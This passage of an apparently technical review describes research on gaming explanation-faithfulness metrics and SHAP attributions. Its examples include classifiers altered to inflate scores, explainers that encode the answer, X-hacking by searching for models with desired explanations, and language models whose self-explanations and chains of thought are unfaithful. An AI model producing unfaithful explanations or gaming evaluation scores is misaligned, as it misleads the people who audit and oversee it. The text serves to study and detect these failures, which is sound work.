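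They interpret the results through Goodhart's law, where the measure is agreement between maps and annotations and the goal is to change the evidence the network uses. They don't reject annotations altogether, and point to work where attribution penalties helped because the targets came from the physics of the problem. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) also trains attributions to match human annotations, but it treats the annotations as weak and possibly incomplete guidance and states that overlap with them does not establish what caused a prediction.

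## Experiments that raise faithfulness scores without better explanations

Faithfulness scores can be gamed, even though testing an explanation on the model itself makes them look harder to game than agreement with a second explainer or with human annotations. The test uses incomplete inputs, and a model's behaviour on these, as on hybrid inputs, can change while its predictions on real inputs all stay the same.

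### The same highlights with a higher score

Hsia and colleagues use a film review as an example: "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier is 70% confident that the review is positive, and the explanation highlights "like", "acting", "is" and "great". Without those words, only "I this movie. The" remains, and confidence falls to 40%. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

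Fragments like "I this movie. The" don't look like real reviews, so a model can treat them differently. If its confidence on this fragment were 0, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, even though the prediction and the highlights hadn't changed. Sufficiency can rise in the same way. The highlighted words alone give a confidence of 0.8, for a score of 0.1, and a confidence of 1 would raise the score to 0.3. For a prediction made with confidence $c$, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$ and sufficiency can't exceed $1-c$, so their sum is at most 1.

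Hsia and colleagues tested this on five text datasets with BERT, an early language model. They changed the classifiers' behaviour only on texts with missing words. As highlights, they used either the top 10% of words according to LIME, integrated gradients or attention (weights that the network gives to words), or a random 10%. The table shows the sum of the two scores for film reviews and for MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages.

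| Highlights | Film reviews: before | Film reviews: after | MultiRC: before | MultiRC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Random | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.29 | 0.47 |

On film reviews, the average faithfulness score rose from 0.14 to 0.78, while the F1 score stayed at 92.4. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.88, and LIME's score reached the maximum of 1. F1 fell in some of the other tests, by at most 1.5 points.

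Random highlights contain no information about the model, yet on the altered classifiers they scored higher than any real method did on the original ones. Some rows in the published tables, including the random rows, are identical for film reviews and BoolQ, which looks like a copying error. The MultiRC rows are not duplicated and show the same pattern.

Sufficiency is also flawed even without tampering. If the model's confidence in the full review is 0.7, highlighted words that produce the same confidence on their own get a score of 0. Words that make the model certain get a better score, 0.3, although they overstate how sure it was.

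### Inflated scores without tampering

Ordinary training leaves a model's outputs for incomplete texts partly to chance, as it does for hybrids. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example in which someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a blank symbol that never occurred in training. Every explanation compares the prediction for a word with the prediction for the blank. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the prediction for the blank is arbitrary.

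Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts too. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of the words hidden at random. This reduced accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

It also lowered the scores. The table shows comprehensiveness, multiplied by 100, for LIME and for a search that tries many sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one.

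| Dataset | LIME: ordinary model | LIME: trained on masked texts | Search: ordinary model | Search: trained on masked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the scores easier to optimise, since it is easier to find a fragment that pushes confidence to 0 or 1 in an ordinary model than in one trained on fragments. The search's lead over LIME also shrank or disappeared on every dataset except SNLI, which fits this account. But the scores could also have dropped partly because a model trained on fragments learns to use whatever words are left, so removing the most important ones should hurt it less. The drop is therefore an upper estimate of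 how much of the original scores was artificial.

Hase and colleagues warn that higher explanation scores are not a reason to prefer the ordinary model. A company that compared the two models by comprehensiveness would pick the ordinary one, even though its scores are less meaningful.

The repair produces a new model, so an outsider can't use it to check explanations of a model that is already deployed. It also addresses only accidental problems. Texts with missing words are easy to recognise even after the extra training, so a developer could still deliberately add special behaviour for them.

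### Explanations that give away the answer

Some explainers are themselves neural networks. One network, the selector, takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a second network predicts the class from those features alone. If the second network succeeds, the selected features seem to contain the evidence for the class.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that the two networks can score well when the explanation encodes the answer instead of giving evidence for it. They trained a method of this kind, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network identified 96% of the digits. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selector had classified the digit itself and selected a pixel in a different position for each digit, so the second network could identify the digit from the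 position.

This follows from the training objective. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a method penalised for each feature it selects does best by selecting at most one. The objective also rewards leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can read the blood test, highlight the right image and omit the test, because the choice of image already reveals the test's result. In synthetic data with such a feature, three methods of this kind included it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

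Retraining after removal, the repair from the SHAP penalty experiments, doesn't solve this problem, because a model retrained on the selected pixels can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues therefore built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator that learns to predict the class from randomly masked inputs, with each feature kept half the time. It isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. EVAL-X classified digits from L2X's selected pixels with 11.4% accuracy, close to guessing among ten digits.

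They also trained a new explainer, REAL-X, whose second network learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does. REAL-X's selections gave an accuracy of 86.7%. This result alone would be weak evidence because REAL-X and EVAL-X are trained so similarly, but other tests support it. REAL-X's selections always included the deciding feature in the synthetic data, and two radiologists who compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays almost always ranked REAL-X's first.

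Hsia and colleagues then designed an explanation that uses only the predicted label, and EVAL-X failed to catch it. For a film review that the model classifies as positive, the explanation highlights words typical of positive reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than ten points below the model's 92.5%.

| Highlighted words | Accuracy under EVAL-X | Caught on average? |
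|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 77.6% | Yes |
| 10 | 83.7% | No |
| 20 | 89.4% | No |
| 100 | 92.4% | No |

With ten words, accuracy varied by about five points between evaluators trained from different random starts, so some would have caught the explanation. With 20 or more, the test clearly failed to catch it. Hsia and colleagues add that someone with access to the evaluator could pass the test with a single word.

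EVAL-X measures how well the selected words predict the label, and words like "brilliant" do predict a positive review. But it does not run the original model, so it can't show whether the model relied on those words. Two models that make the same prediction for different reasons would get the same highlights. The highlights would also look just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

If a review contains both "brilliant" and "dull", the explanation highlights only "brilliant" when the model predicts positive and only "dull" when it predicts negative. Either way, the choice of word reveals the prediction but hides the evidence against it from the reader. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this as encoding. Roughly, an explanation encodes if the choice of features helps to predict the label beyond what the values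 of those features reveal. An explanation that doesn't encode has to include all the informative inputs used to produce it, which here means both words.

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X, remove-and-retrain and a third score, FRESH, can all fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones, and they propose a new score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly. They also asked a large language model to explain the sentiment of film reviews without encoding, and used STRIPE-X to show that the model's explanations encoded anyway. Encoding can therefore occur even when nobody has trained an explainer to raise a score.

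### How far this applies to SHAP

Hsia and colleagues' first result very probably applies to SHAP, which they did not test. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the list of top features from an explainer. Since the scores rose even for random lists, they should also rise for a list from SHAP.

The effect on the SHAP values is less certain. SHAP also runs the model on incomplete inputs, so changing how the model behaves on those inputs can change the values, as in the mortgage example. The score would rise for highlights computed from the original model, but a user who computed SHAP values for the altered model might see different highlights.

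These results are less certain to hold for tabular data, because all five datasets were text, where a gap is easy to recognise. If software fills a gap in a table with another applicant's income, the combined row may look like an ordinary applicant, and Hsia and colleagues caution that their method may fail when altered inputs look realistic. The score should be easiest to inflate when features are strongly correlated, because more of the combined rows are then impossible, but their experiments don't test this.

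Encoding is less of a concern for standard SHAP, which follows a fixed formula and does not learn alongside a second network, so it cannot develop a code. The risk returns when developers train a network to produce explanations quickly. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the weights of a simple local model could hide the answer in those weights, and a network that outputs SHAP-like values might do the same if its training rewards accurate predictions from those values.

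### When optimising a score is legitimate

Hsia and colleagues say that the purpose of a benchmark is to inspire efforts to improve scores on it, and that lowering the error rate on the image benchmark ImageNet required real advances in computer vision. They object that a developer can improve faithfulness scores without any comparable advance.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) left the model unchanged and searched for the explanation with the best score. The score was the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of removed or retained words. The search built a ranking one word at a time and kept the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The model classified film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

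If the search exploited quirks of its target, its explanations should do badly on other tests. The table shows two other scores and the results of a test with planted words. The first score is the share of predictions that change when the top-ranked word is removed. The second is the share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, before the prediction changes. The last column, explained below, is the average over six versions of the planted-word test.

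| Explainer | Target score | Predictions changed by removing top word | Words removed before change (lower is better) | Planted words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.72 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.62 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.47 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 0.72 |
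| Plain gradients | 0.22 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.01 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.20 |

The search did well on the other two scores. Zhou and Shah also added noise to its rankings to see whether a high score depended on a few unusual fragments. The score fell slightly faster than for other explainers but stayed the highest, even after many words had swapped places in the ranking. Zhou and Shah conclude that concerns about Goodhart's law are largely unfounded here, and they recommend the search to practitioners.

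The two other scores add little independent evidence, because they also delete words and run the same model. If the model behaves oddly on fragments, all three scores can be misleading. Zhou and Shah also tested the search on two more scores. It came third on one, a rank correlation on which removing one word at a time is guaranteed to come first. Random rankings came first on the other, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in that score.

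The planted words are a stronger test because the researchers know what the model has to use. They replaced each sentence's label with a coin flip, so nothing in the original text could predict it, and then edited the text to include clues to the new label. The clue was an extra word such as "terrible" or "excellent" in some versions, an extra sentence in others, and a change to small words and punctuation in others. They trained a new model on these texts and checked what fraction of the clue words each explainer ranked at the top.

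The search and LIME have the same average on this test, although the search's target score is 11% higher. Optimising for the target score therefore made the explanations of the model neither more nor less accurate. The other explainers also rank differently on this test than on the target score. Plain gradients have by far the lowest target score of the real methods, but they found more planted words than integrated gradients did.

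Tests of this kind are hard to game directly because only the researchers know where the planted words are. Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments on models with known feature contributions have the same advantage. An explainer can, however, search for the explanation with the best comprehensiveness score, because that score depends only on the input and the model, and the explainer can use both.

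Researchers can only test mechanisms that they know how to plant. Several explainers, including SHAP, found nearly all the single extra words, but none found more than 65% of the clues when these were small words and punctuation. A model may also need only some of the planted words. If the added sentence is "This is a great movie!", the model could rely on "great" alone, and an explainer that correctly reported this would lose marks for omitting the rest. Success on planted clues is therefore good evidence about an explainer in general, but weak evidence about its explanation of a particular credit model.

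Hase and colleagues accept direct optimisation of these scores only if the model has been trained on incomplete inputs. This is sensible, because the optimisation then searches for words that matter to the model on the kind of input it has learned to handle. Good results on planted features would strengthen the case, but neither would show that the explanation helps the people who use it.

Zhou and Shah's target also depends only on the order of the features. Suppose one explanation gives income 90% of the credit and debt 10%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Both rank income first, so they get the same faithfulness score, although their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69. A good score on this target therefore doesn't confirm that a concentrated explanation divides the credit in the right proportions.

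### Settings that change the result

Faithfulness scores depend on how the software removes a feature. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: cutting them out, replacing them with a blank symbol, replacing them with zeros, making the network ignore their positions, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes. They trained ten models for each combination of two architectures and two datasets, removed the same random words in all five ways, and measured accuracy.

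Of the ways to remove words, making the network ignore them and replacing them with a blank symbol disturbed the models least. On film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the blank symbol did. Cutting the words out, as Zhou and Shah did, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best option. Averaging over plausible substitutes was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option, even though it sounds the most realistic.

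These figures are for accuracy, but they also matter for comprehensiveness. A removal method that confuses the model more will usually cause a larger fall in confidence, and the whole fall counts towards the explanation's comprehensiveness score. Someone could therefore raise every explanation's score by switching from blanks to zeros. Training on incomplete texts removed most of the differences between removal methods, which is another reason to do it.

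Changing an explainer's settings can shift one score and leave another almost unchanged. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, add a setting called temperature to a gradient-based explainer for images. A higher temperature spreads the credit more evenly and makes it less sensitive to small changes in the input. Compared with the next-best method, their explainer was about 47 times as stable on average, but only 0.44% better on three faithfulness scores. Myana and colleagues explain that these three scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked.

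They also report that its maps locate objects better, so the extra stability did not come from making the maps useless. But at an extremely high temperature, every pixel would get the same credit, so the explanation would be very stable but wouldn't show which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues chose a moderate temperature by experiment, because their theory can't determine the best one. Choosing by stability score alone would lead to a higher temperature.

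### Scores for what language models say about themselves

Large language models can write plausible explanations of their answers that are not faithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) presents CC-SHAP, a score that uses SHAP values to measure whether the same parts of the prompt influence the answer and the explanation.

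The computation has three steps:

1. Compute a SHAP value for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, for each token that the model generates.
2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, so that answers and explanations are comparable, and average over the generated tokens. This gives one list of shares for the answer, $c^P$, and one for the explanation, $c^E$.
3. Compare the lists with cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1:

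$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c^P_j\, c^E_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c^P_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c^E_j)^2}}$$

Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and eight existing tests to 11 then-current models, on five tasks with 100 examples each. Models tuned for chat usually scored higher than their base versions. On one reasoning task, for example, the score for explanations given after the answer rose from −0.08 to 0.18 for Mistral 7B. The existing tests disagreed widely. On the same task, the share of one LLaMA 2 model's explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test, so a company could have gotten a good result by choosing which test to use.

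CC-SHAP is useful because it doesn't require editing the prompt or judging what an explanation means. But this is also its main weakness, because the score depends on which tokens influenced the explanation and not on what the explanation claims. If a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the postcode also leads it to falsely claim that the applicant missed payments, the score can be high. An explanation that merely restates the answer would probably score well too.

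Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the tests they compared measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also report that CC-SHAP varies little between runs even when the model writes different explanations, because the contributions of the prompt tokens stay almost the same. They count this as robustness, but it may also mean that the score barely responds to changes in the explanation.

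The highest average score in their main results, 0.35, went to GPT-2, the weakest model, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing. A model that guesses can still be consistent, so a high score does not show that its reasoning is trustworthy. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also found, on a much larger scale, that this kind of consistency was largely unrelated to whether the answer was correct. It tested 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 decisions by two language models, using LIME and a gradient-based explainer instead of SHAP.

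The same study found that rank correlation separates good explanations from bad ones better than cosine similarity does. This may be because one large share can dominate cosine similarity. If the shares are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for the answer and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) for the explanation, the cosine similarity is above 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.5 because the second and third tokens swap places. The choice of formula can therefore also turn a mediocre score into an excellent one.

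To test whether such scores detect unfaithful explanations, researchers need cases where they have independent grounds for deciding which explanation should be faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates these cases by editing what a language model knows. This resembles planting words in film reviews and has a similar limitation, because the benchmark depends on the edits working as intended. The researchers left CC-SHAP out of their experiments on model size because it was too slow. Parcalabescu and Frank had needed about four minutes per example, and longer prompts take more time.

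Later work has mostly studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the model doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed this test were faithful by other measures. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2026), Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning in individual answers and found that detection is harder with more advanced models.

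## Experiments that pick among equally accurate models by their SHAP values

A developer can also raise an attribution score without altering any model, as in the earlier example of training fifty near-equal models and keeping the one with the lowest entropy. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define the set of near-equal models as

$$R_\epsilon = \{h : M(h) \ge M(h_0) - \epsilon\}$$

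Here $M$ is a performance measure such as accuracy, $h_0$ is the best model found, and $\epsilon$ is how much worse another model may be and still count as near-equal. Accuracy gives little reason to prefer any one model in this set, but somebody has to choose one.

### The resemblance to p-hacking

Choosing a model by its SHAP values resembles p-hacking, which is running many statistical analyses and reporting only those with significant results. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, is below 0.05. Someone who runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result.

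*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name "X-hacking" for deliberately searching for a model that has acceptable accuracy and the desired explanation. The chosen model is genuine and its SHAP values may be correct. The explanation misleads people only because they never see the other models, which would have supported a different explanation.

The same arithmetic applies to attribution scores. If the entropies of 50 near-equal models follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean. Saadallah's penalty lowered entropy by 0.18 in classification. If near-equal models differed in entropy with a standard deviation of 0.08, picking the lowest of 50 would lower entropy by the same amount on average, without any penalty.

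Selection also happens unintentionally. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes researchers who analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Those who opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support, while those who favoured it tended to find the opposite. The paper warns that AI agents can now run many plausible analyses with little effort, which makes selective reporting easier to do and harder to detect.

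### An hour of automated search

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and normally returns the most accurate one. Sharma and colleagues ran the AutoML package auto-sklearn for an hour on each of 23 public two-class datasets, covering subjects such as credit approval, diabetes and customer churn. They called a model "defensible" if it was at least as accurate as a random forest with default settings. For each model, they computed SHAP values for 100 test cases using 50 background cases, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value.

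The researchers then checked whether the forest's most important feature was still among the top three features in the more accurate models. It stayed in the top three of all of them in about a third of the datasets, and dropped out of the top three in almost all of them in a similar share. The software optimised only accuracy, so an analyst with no interest in the explanation could have found any of these models.

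These results differ in how much freedom they give an analyst to choose an explanation. If almost every more accurate model disagrees with the forest, the forest is unusual, and an analyst who reports another model is not hiding much. An analyst has the most room for selective reporting when the more accurate models disagree among themselves. The default forest is also a weak baseline. A model can be much more accurate than the forest, and its explanation may differ for that reason. A place in the top three means little on the blood donation dataset, which has only four features.

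A feature's rank can stay the same while the direction of its effect changes. On a heart disease dataset, the forest's top three features, including height, kept nearly the same importance in the other models. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a straight line to each model's SHAP values for height. The slope was negative in several more accurate models, but positive or flat in the forest and others. An analyst could therefore present height as either raising or lowering the predicted risk. Concentration scores ignore signs, so they would not reflect this difference.

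### Searching for a particular explanation

In their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues searched for models with both high accuracy and a low average absolute SHAP value for a chosen feature. They ran the search for 12 hours on the forest's top four features in each dataset, 92 features in total. They compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next.

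For most features, Bayesian optimisation found a lower SHAP value than random search. On average, it reached random search's lowest value three hours sooner, and the researchers describe it as about three times as fast. For the remaining features, random search found the lower value, and it reached Bayesian optimisation's lowest value about 55 minutes sooner.

For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model, and Sharma and colleagues consider these features robust to X-hacking. But the searches did not require the SHAP value to fall below any limit, so any model as accurate as the forest should have counted as defensible. The searches therefore seem to have failed because they could not match the forest's accuracy. This is weaker evidence of robustness than finding accurate models and being unable to change the feature's SHAP value.

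Shrinking the spread of a model's predictions can also lower a feature's absolute SHAP value, as in the earlier example of the stability penalty. If a model classifies cases as positive above 0.5, moving every probability halfway towards 0.5 halves every SHAP value without changing any classification. The target feature's share of the total attribution also stays the same.

A separate comparison avoids this problem by using ranks. Within an hour, the directed search found a defensible model with the forest's top feature outside the top three for 15 of the 23 datasets. These searches took from 3 seconds on a breast cancer dataset to 55 minutes on a credit dataset, with a median of 47 seconds. Sharma and colleagues call this ten times faster than the first method on average. Much of that difference arises because the first method always ran for its full hour before anyone looked at the explanations.

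The experiments show that such a search takes little compute, though the researchers present no case of anyone using it in practice. The experiments targeted individual features rather than attribution scores. A developer could replace the second goal with SHAP entropy, but the experiments don't show how far entropy would fall or whether anyone would understand the chosen models better.

### How credit moves between features

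Credit moves most easily between features that carry the same information, as in the earlier mortgage example. Sharma and colleagues simulated this with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are both noisy copies of a hidden quantity $f_0$. The target is $f_3$:

$$f_1 = 10f_0 + \text{noise}_1, \qquad f_2 = 20f_0 + \text{noise}_2, \qquad f_3 = 3f_1 + 4f_2 + \text{a little noise}$$

Without noise in the features, $f_2$ is always twice $f_1$. The following models then make identical predictions:

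| Model | Credit |
|---|---|
| $3f_1 + 4f_2$ | 27% to $f_1$, 73% to $f_2$ |
| $11f_1$ | All to $f_1$ |
| $5.5f_2$ | All to $f_2$ |
| $-11f_1 + 11f_2$ | Negative for $f_1$ when the prediction is above average, positive for $f_2$ |

The last model reverses the apparent effect of $f_1$, and $f_2$ makes up for it.

Noise gives each feature some information that the other lacks, so moving the credit now reduces accuracy. The hidden quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5, which gives the target a standard deviation of about 160. If the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only $f_2$ has a typical error of about 3.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the error is about 33.

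Sharma and colleagues evaluated 50 models and found the same pattern. Moving credit did not reduce accuracy when there was no noise, reduced it a little with low noise and reduced it much more with high noise. In another simulation, they could reverse the SHAP values of a feature whose information other variables also contained, but not those of a feature with unique information. They add that a feature becomes easier to reverse as more variables duplicate its information.

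### What independence rules out

Sharma and colleagues conclude from these simulations that if all features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy. This conclusion is too strong, because equally accurate models can still make different predictions and so have different SHAP values.

For a counterexample, let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct class is 1 if both are 1 and 0 if both are 0. If they differ, a coin flip decides the class. No model can be right more than 75% of the time on average, and all four models below reach this limit. The SHAP values are for the input (1,1).

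| Model | Accuracy | Mean squared error | SHAP values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 75% | 0.25 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| $b$ | 75% | 0.25 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| $ab$ | 75% | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.69 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 75% | 0.125 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 |

A developer who compares models only by accuracy can choose the one with the highest or lowest entropy, and can give all the credit to whichever feature is more convenient. Squared error separates the last model from the others because it is lower on average when a model outputs 0.5 for cases where both classes are equally likely. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy, so their experiments allow this kind of choice.

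A stricter performance measure reduces the freedom to choose among models but doesn't remove it, because models within the tolerance can still differ in how much they rely on each feature. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, prove this for linear models with uncorrelated features. They measure a feature's importance by how much the error grows when the feature's values are replaced with values from unrelated cases. The importances of all near-equal models form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per feature. Models on its surface have the same error, but some rely less on one feature and more on another.

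Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where the features and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best model has a squared error of 1. With a 5% tolerance, the weights (1.16, 0.84) and (0.84, 1.16) are both acceptable and have equal errors, so a developer can choose which feature ranks first. But when both features equal 1, entropy falls only from 0.69 to 0.68. In this example, independence and a small tolerance limit changes in entropy much more than changes in the ranking.

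### How much choice the software leaves

Woźnica and colleagues proposed a measure of how much room for X-hacking a set of near-equal models offers. For each feature, they calculate the share of models that rank it in their top $k$. They then take the highest share and subtract it from 1:

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_f \frac{\text{near-equal models with } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-equal models}}$$

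If the feature that most often ranks in the top three does so in only 40% of models, the result is 0.6. Woźnica and colleagues compared two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. H2O users were considerably more exposed, although H2O produced smaller sets of near-equal models. Its models also disagreed more in their predictions. The number of near-equal models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

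The comparison used permutation importance, which measures how much performance drops when a feature's values are shuffled, so it is indirect evidence about SHAP. The researchers also had to calculate importance differently for some H2O models, which may account for part of the gap. The gap persisted at every tolerance from 1% to 25% of the best score, but at 25% a model with an AUC of 0.64 counts as nearly equal to one with an AUC of 0.86.

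A value of 0 guarantees agreement on only one feature, although Woźnica and colleagues say it leaves no room for manipulating the story. If every credit model ranks income first, the value is 0, but a developer may still be able to choose whether age ranks second or last.

### Selection without intent

An ordinary training setting can determine a model's explanation. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The models came from 100 random splits of the patients into training and test sets, each with 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

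Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but different genes ranked highly in their explanations. LIME ranked the gene HMGCS2 in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, but never for weakly regularised ones. It ranked CCK in the top 50 in 2 divisions for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised ones. SHAP values also changed steadily with the strength of the penalty. The SHAP calculation was deterministic for a given logistic regression model, so these changes came from differences between the models.

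The default setting in scikit-learn, a popular software library, was on the weakly regularised side every time. A researcher who kept the default would report one set of genes without knowing that there was another. Strongly regularised models were consistently slightly more accurate, so always choosing the most accurate model would not have been neutral either.

Someone can also rerun the explainer on a single model and choose among the results. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of retraining from that of drawing new background data. Retraining generally mattered more on small datasets, and the background data mattered more on large ones. On one large loan dataset, they explained a neural network's predictions five times, each with a different random background of 100 cases. The most important feature for the same applicant differed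 in 43% of the pairs of runs.

The SHAP values differed little between these runs, so a stability score based on distance would look good. Replacing random backgrounds with a few cluster averages made the runs more consistent, so a developer who picked the background by stability alone would choose the averages. But the averages also moved the explanations further from those computed with all the training data. In 78% to 90% of the comparisons on the loan data, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanations by more than the researchers' threshold.

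Sharma and colleagues used only 50 background cases, so some of the variation they found might also come from the explainer. They averaged importance over 100 cases, which should reduce this noise, but repeating the explanations for each model could measure it.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Researchers have proposed several ways to report a feature's importance across many accurate models instead of just one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among models that predict well. Dong and Rudin's clouds also show trade-offs, such as a feature that matters only when another does not. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports the full distribution of each feature's importance.

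A stricter option is to report only what all the good models agree on. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this for the sign of each attribution and for which feature in each pair matters more. With 20 features, one explanation contains 20 signs and 190 comparisons. A wider tolerance admits more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them, until eventually nothing useful remains.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that SHAP explanations matched the true relationships in the data better when models with nearly equal accuracy agreed on their feature rankings. This supports using agreement to judge claims about the data, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected them still needs an explanation of that particular model.

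To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data run an independent AutoML search, plot the distribution of the resulting models' SHAP summaries, and check where the published model falls. An extreme position would be consistent with selection, but one in 20 honestly chosen models would also fall in the most extreme 5%. The reviewer would miss selection if many models supported the desired story. The reviewer's search may also cover different models from those a reasonable analyst would have tried.

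The types of model included in a search can greatly change the distribution of a feature's importance. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), one feature based on prior offences ranged from unimportant to the most important of all features among decision trees that performed almost equally well. Most trees were near one end of that range or the other. When the search covered several types of model, many of the values fell in the middle. Someone could therefore present the feature as moderately important by choosing which types of model to include.

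Averaging has the same weakness. Bensmail simulated researchers who average explanations over a range of regularisation strengths and report the top 50 genes. On average, 41 of the 50 reported genes were also in the top 50 of a single model, and which model that was depended largely on where the researcher had centred the range. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. Those reports included about 3 of the 11 genes found only in the most strongly regularised models, while reports with the range centred on those models included about 9.

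An average may not describe any real model. Bensmail also reconstructed a published study's method and retrained its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The model closest to the averaged list contained only 23 of its 50 genes, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

### Registering the search in advance

The other main remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers record a time-stamped plan before they see the results. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose doing this twice. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the features, how they will divide the data, and the performance measures and baselines they will use. They register again after choosing a model but before using the test data.

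Early choices can greatly change a result. In an earlier study by Hofman and others, a model could predict with close to 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least 10 reposts, but a model predicting the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach 10 reposts, so high accuracy is easy to achieve on the first task. A researcher who tried both could publish only the impressive result.

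Hofman and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to use their template on a prediction exercise and interviewed them. They report that several participants might have produced biased performance estimates without the template. They acknowledge that a plan doesn't necessarily stop people from making decisions based on the data, though it discourages this and lets readers see which choices came after the plan.

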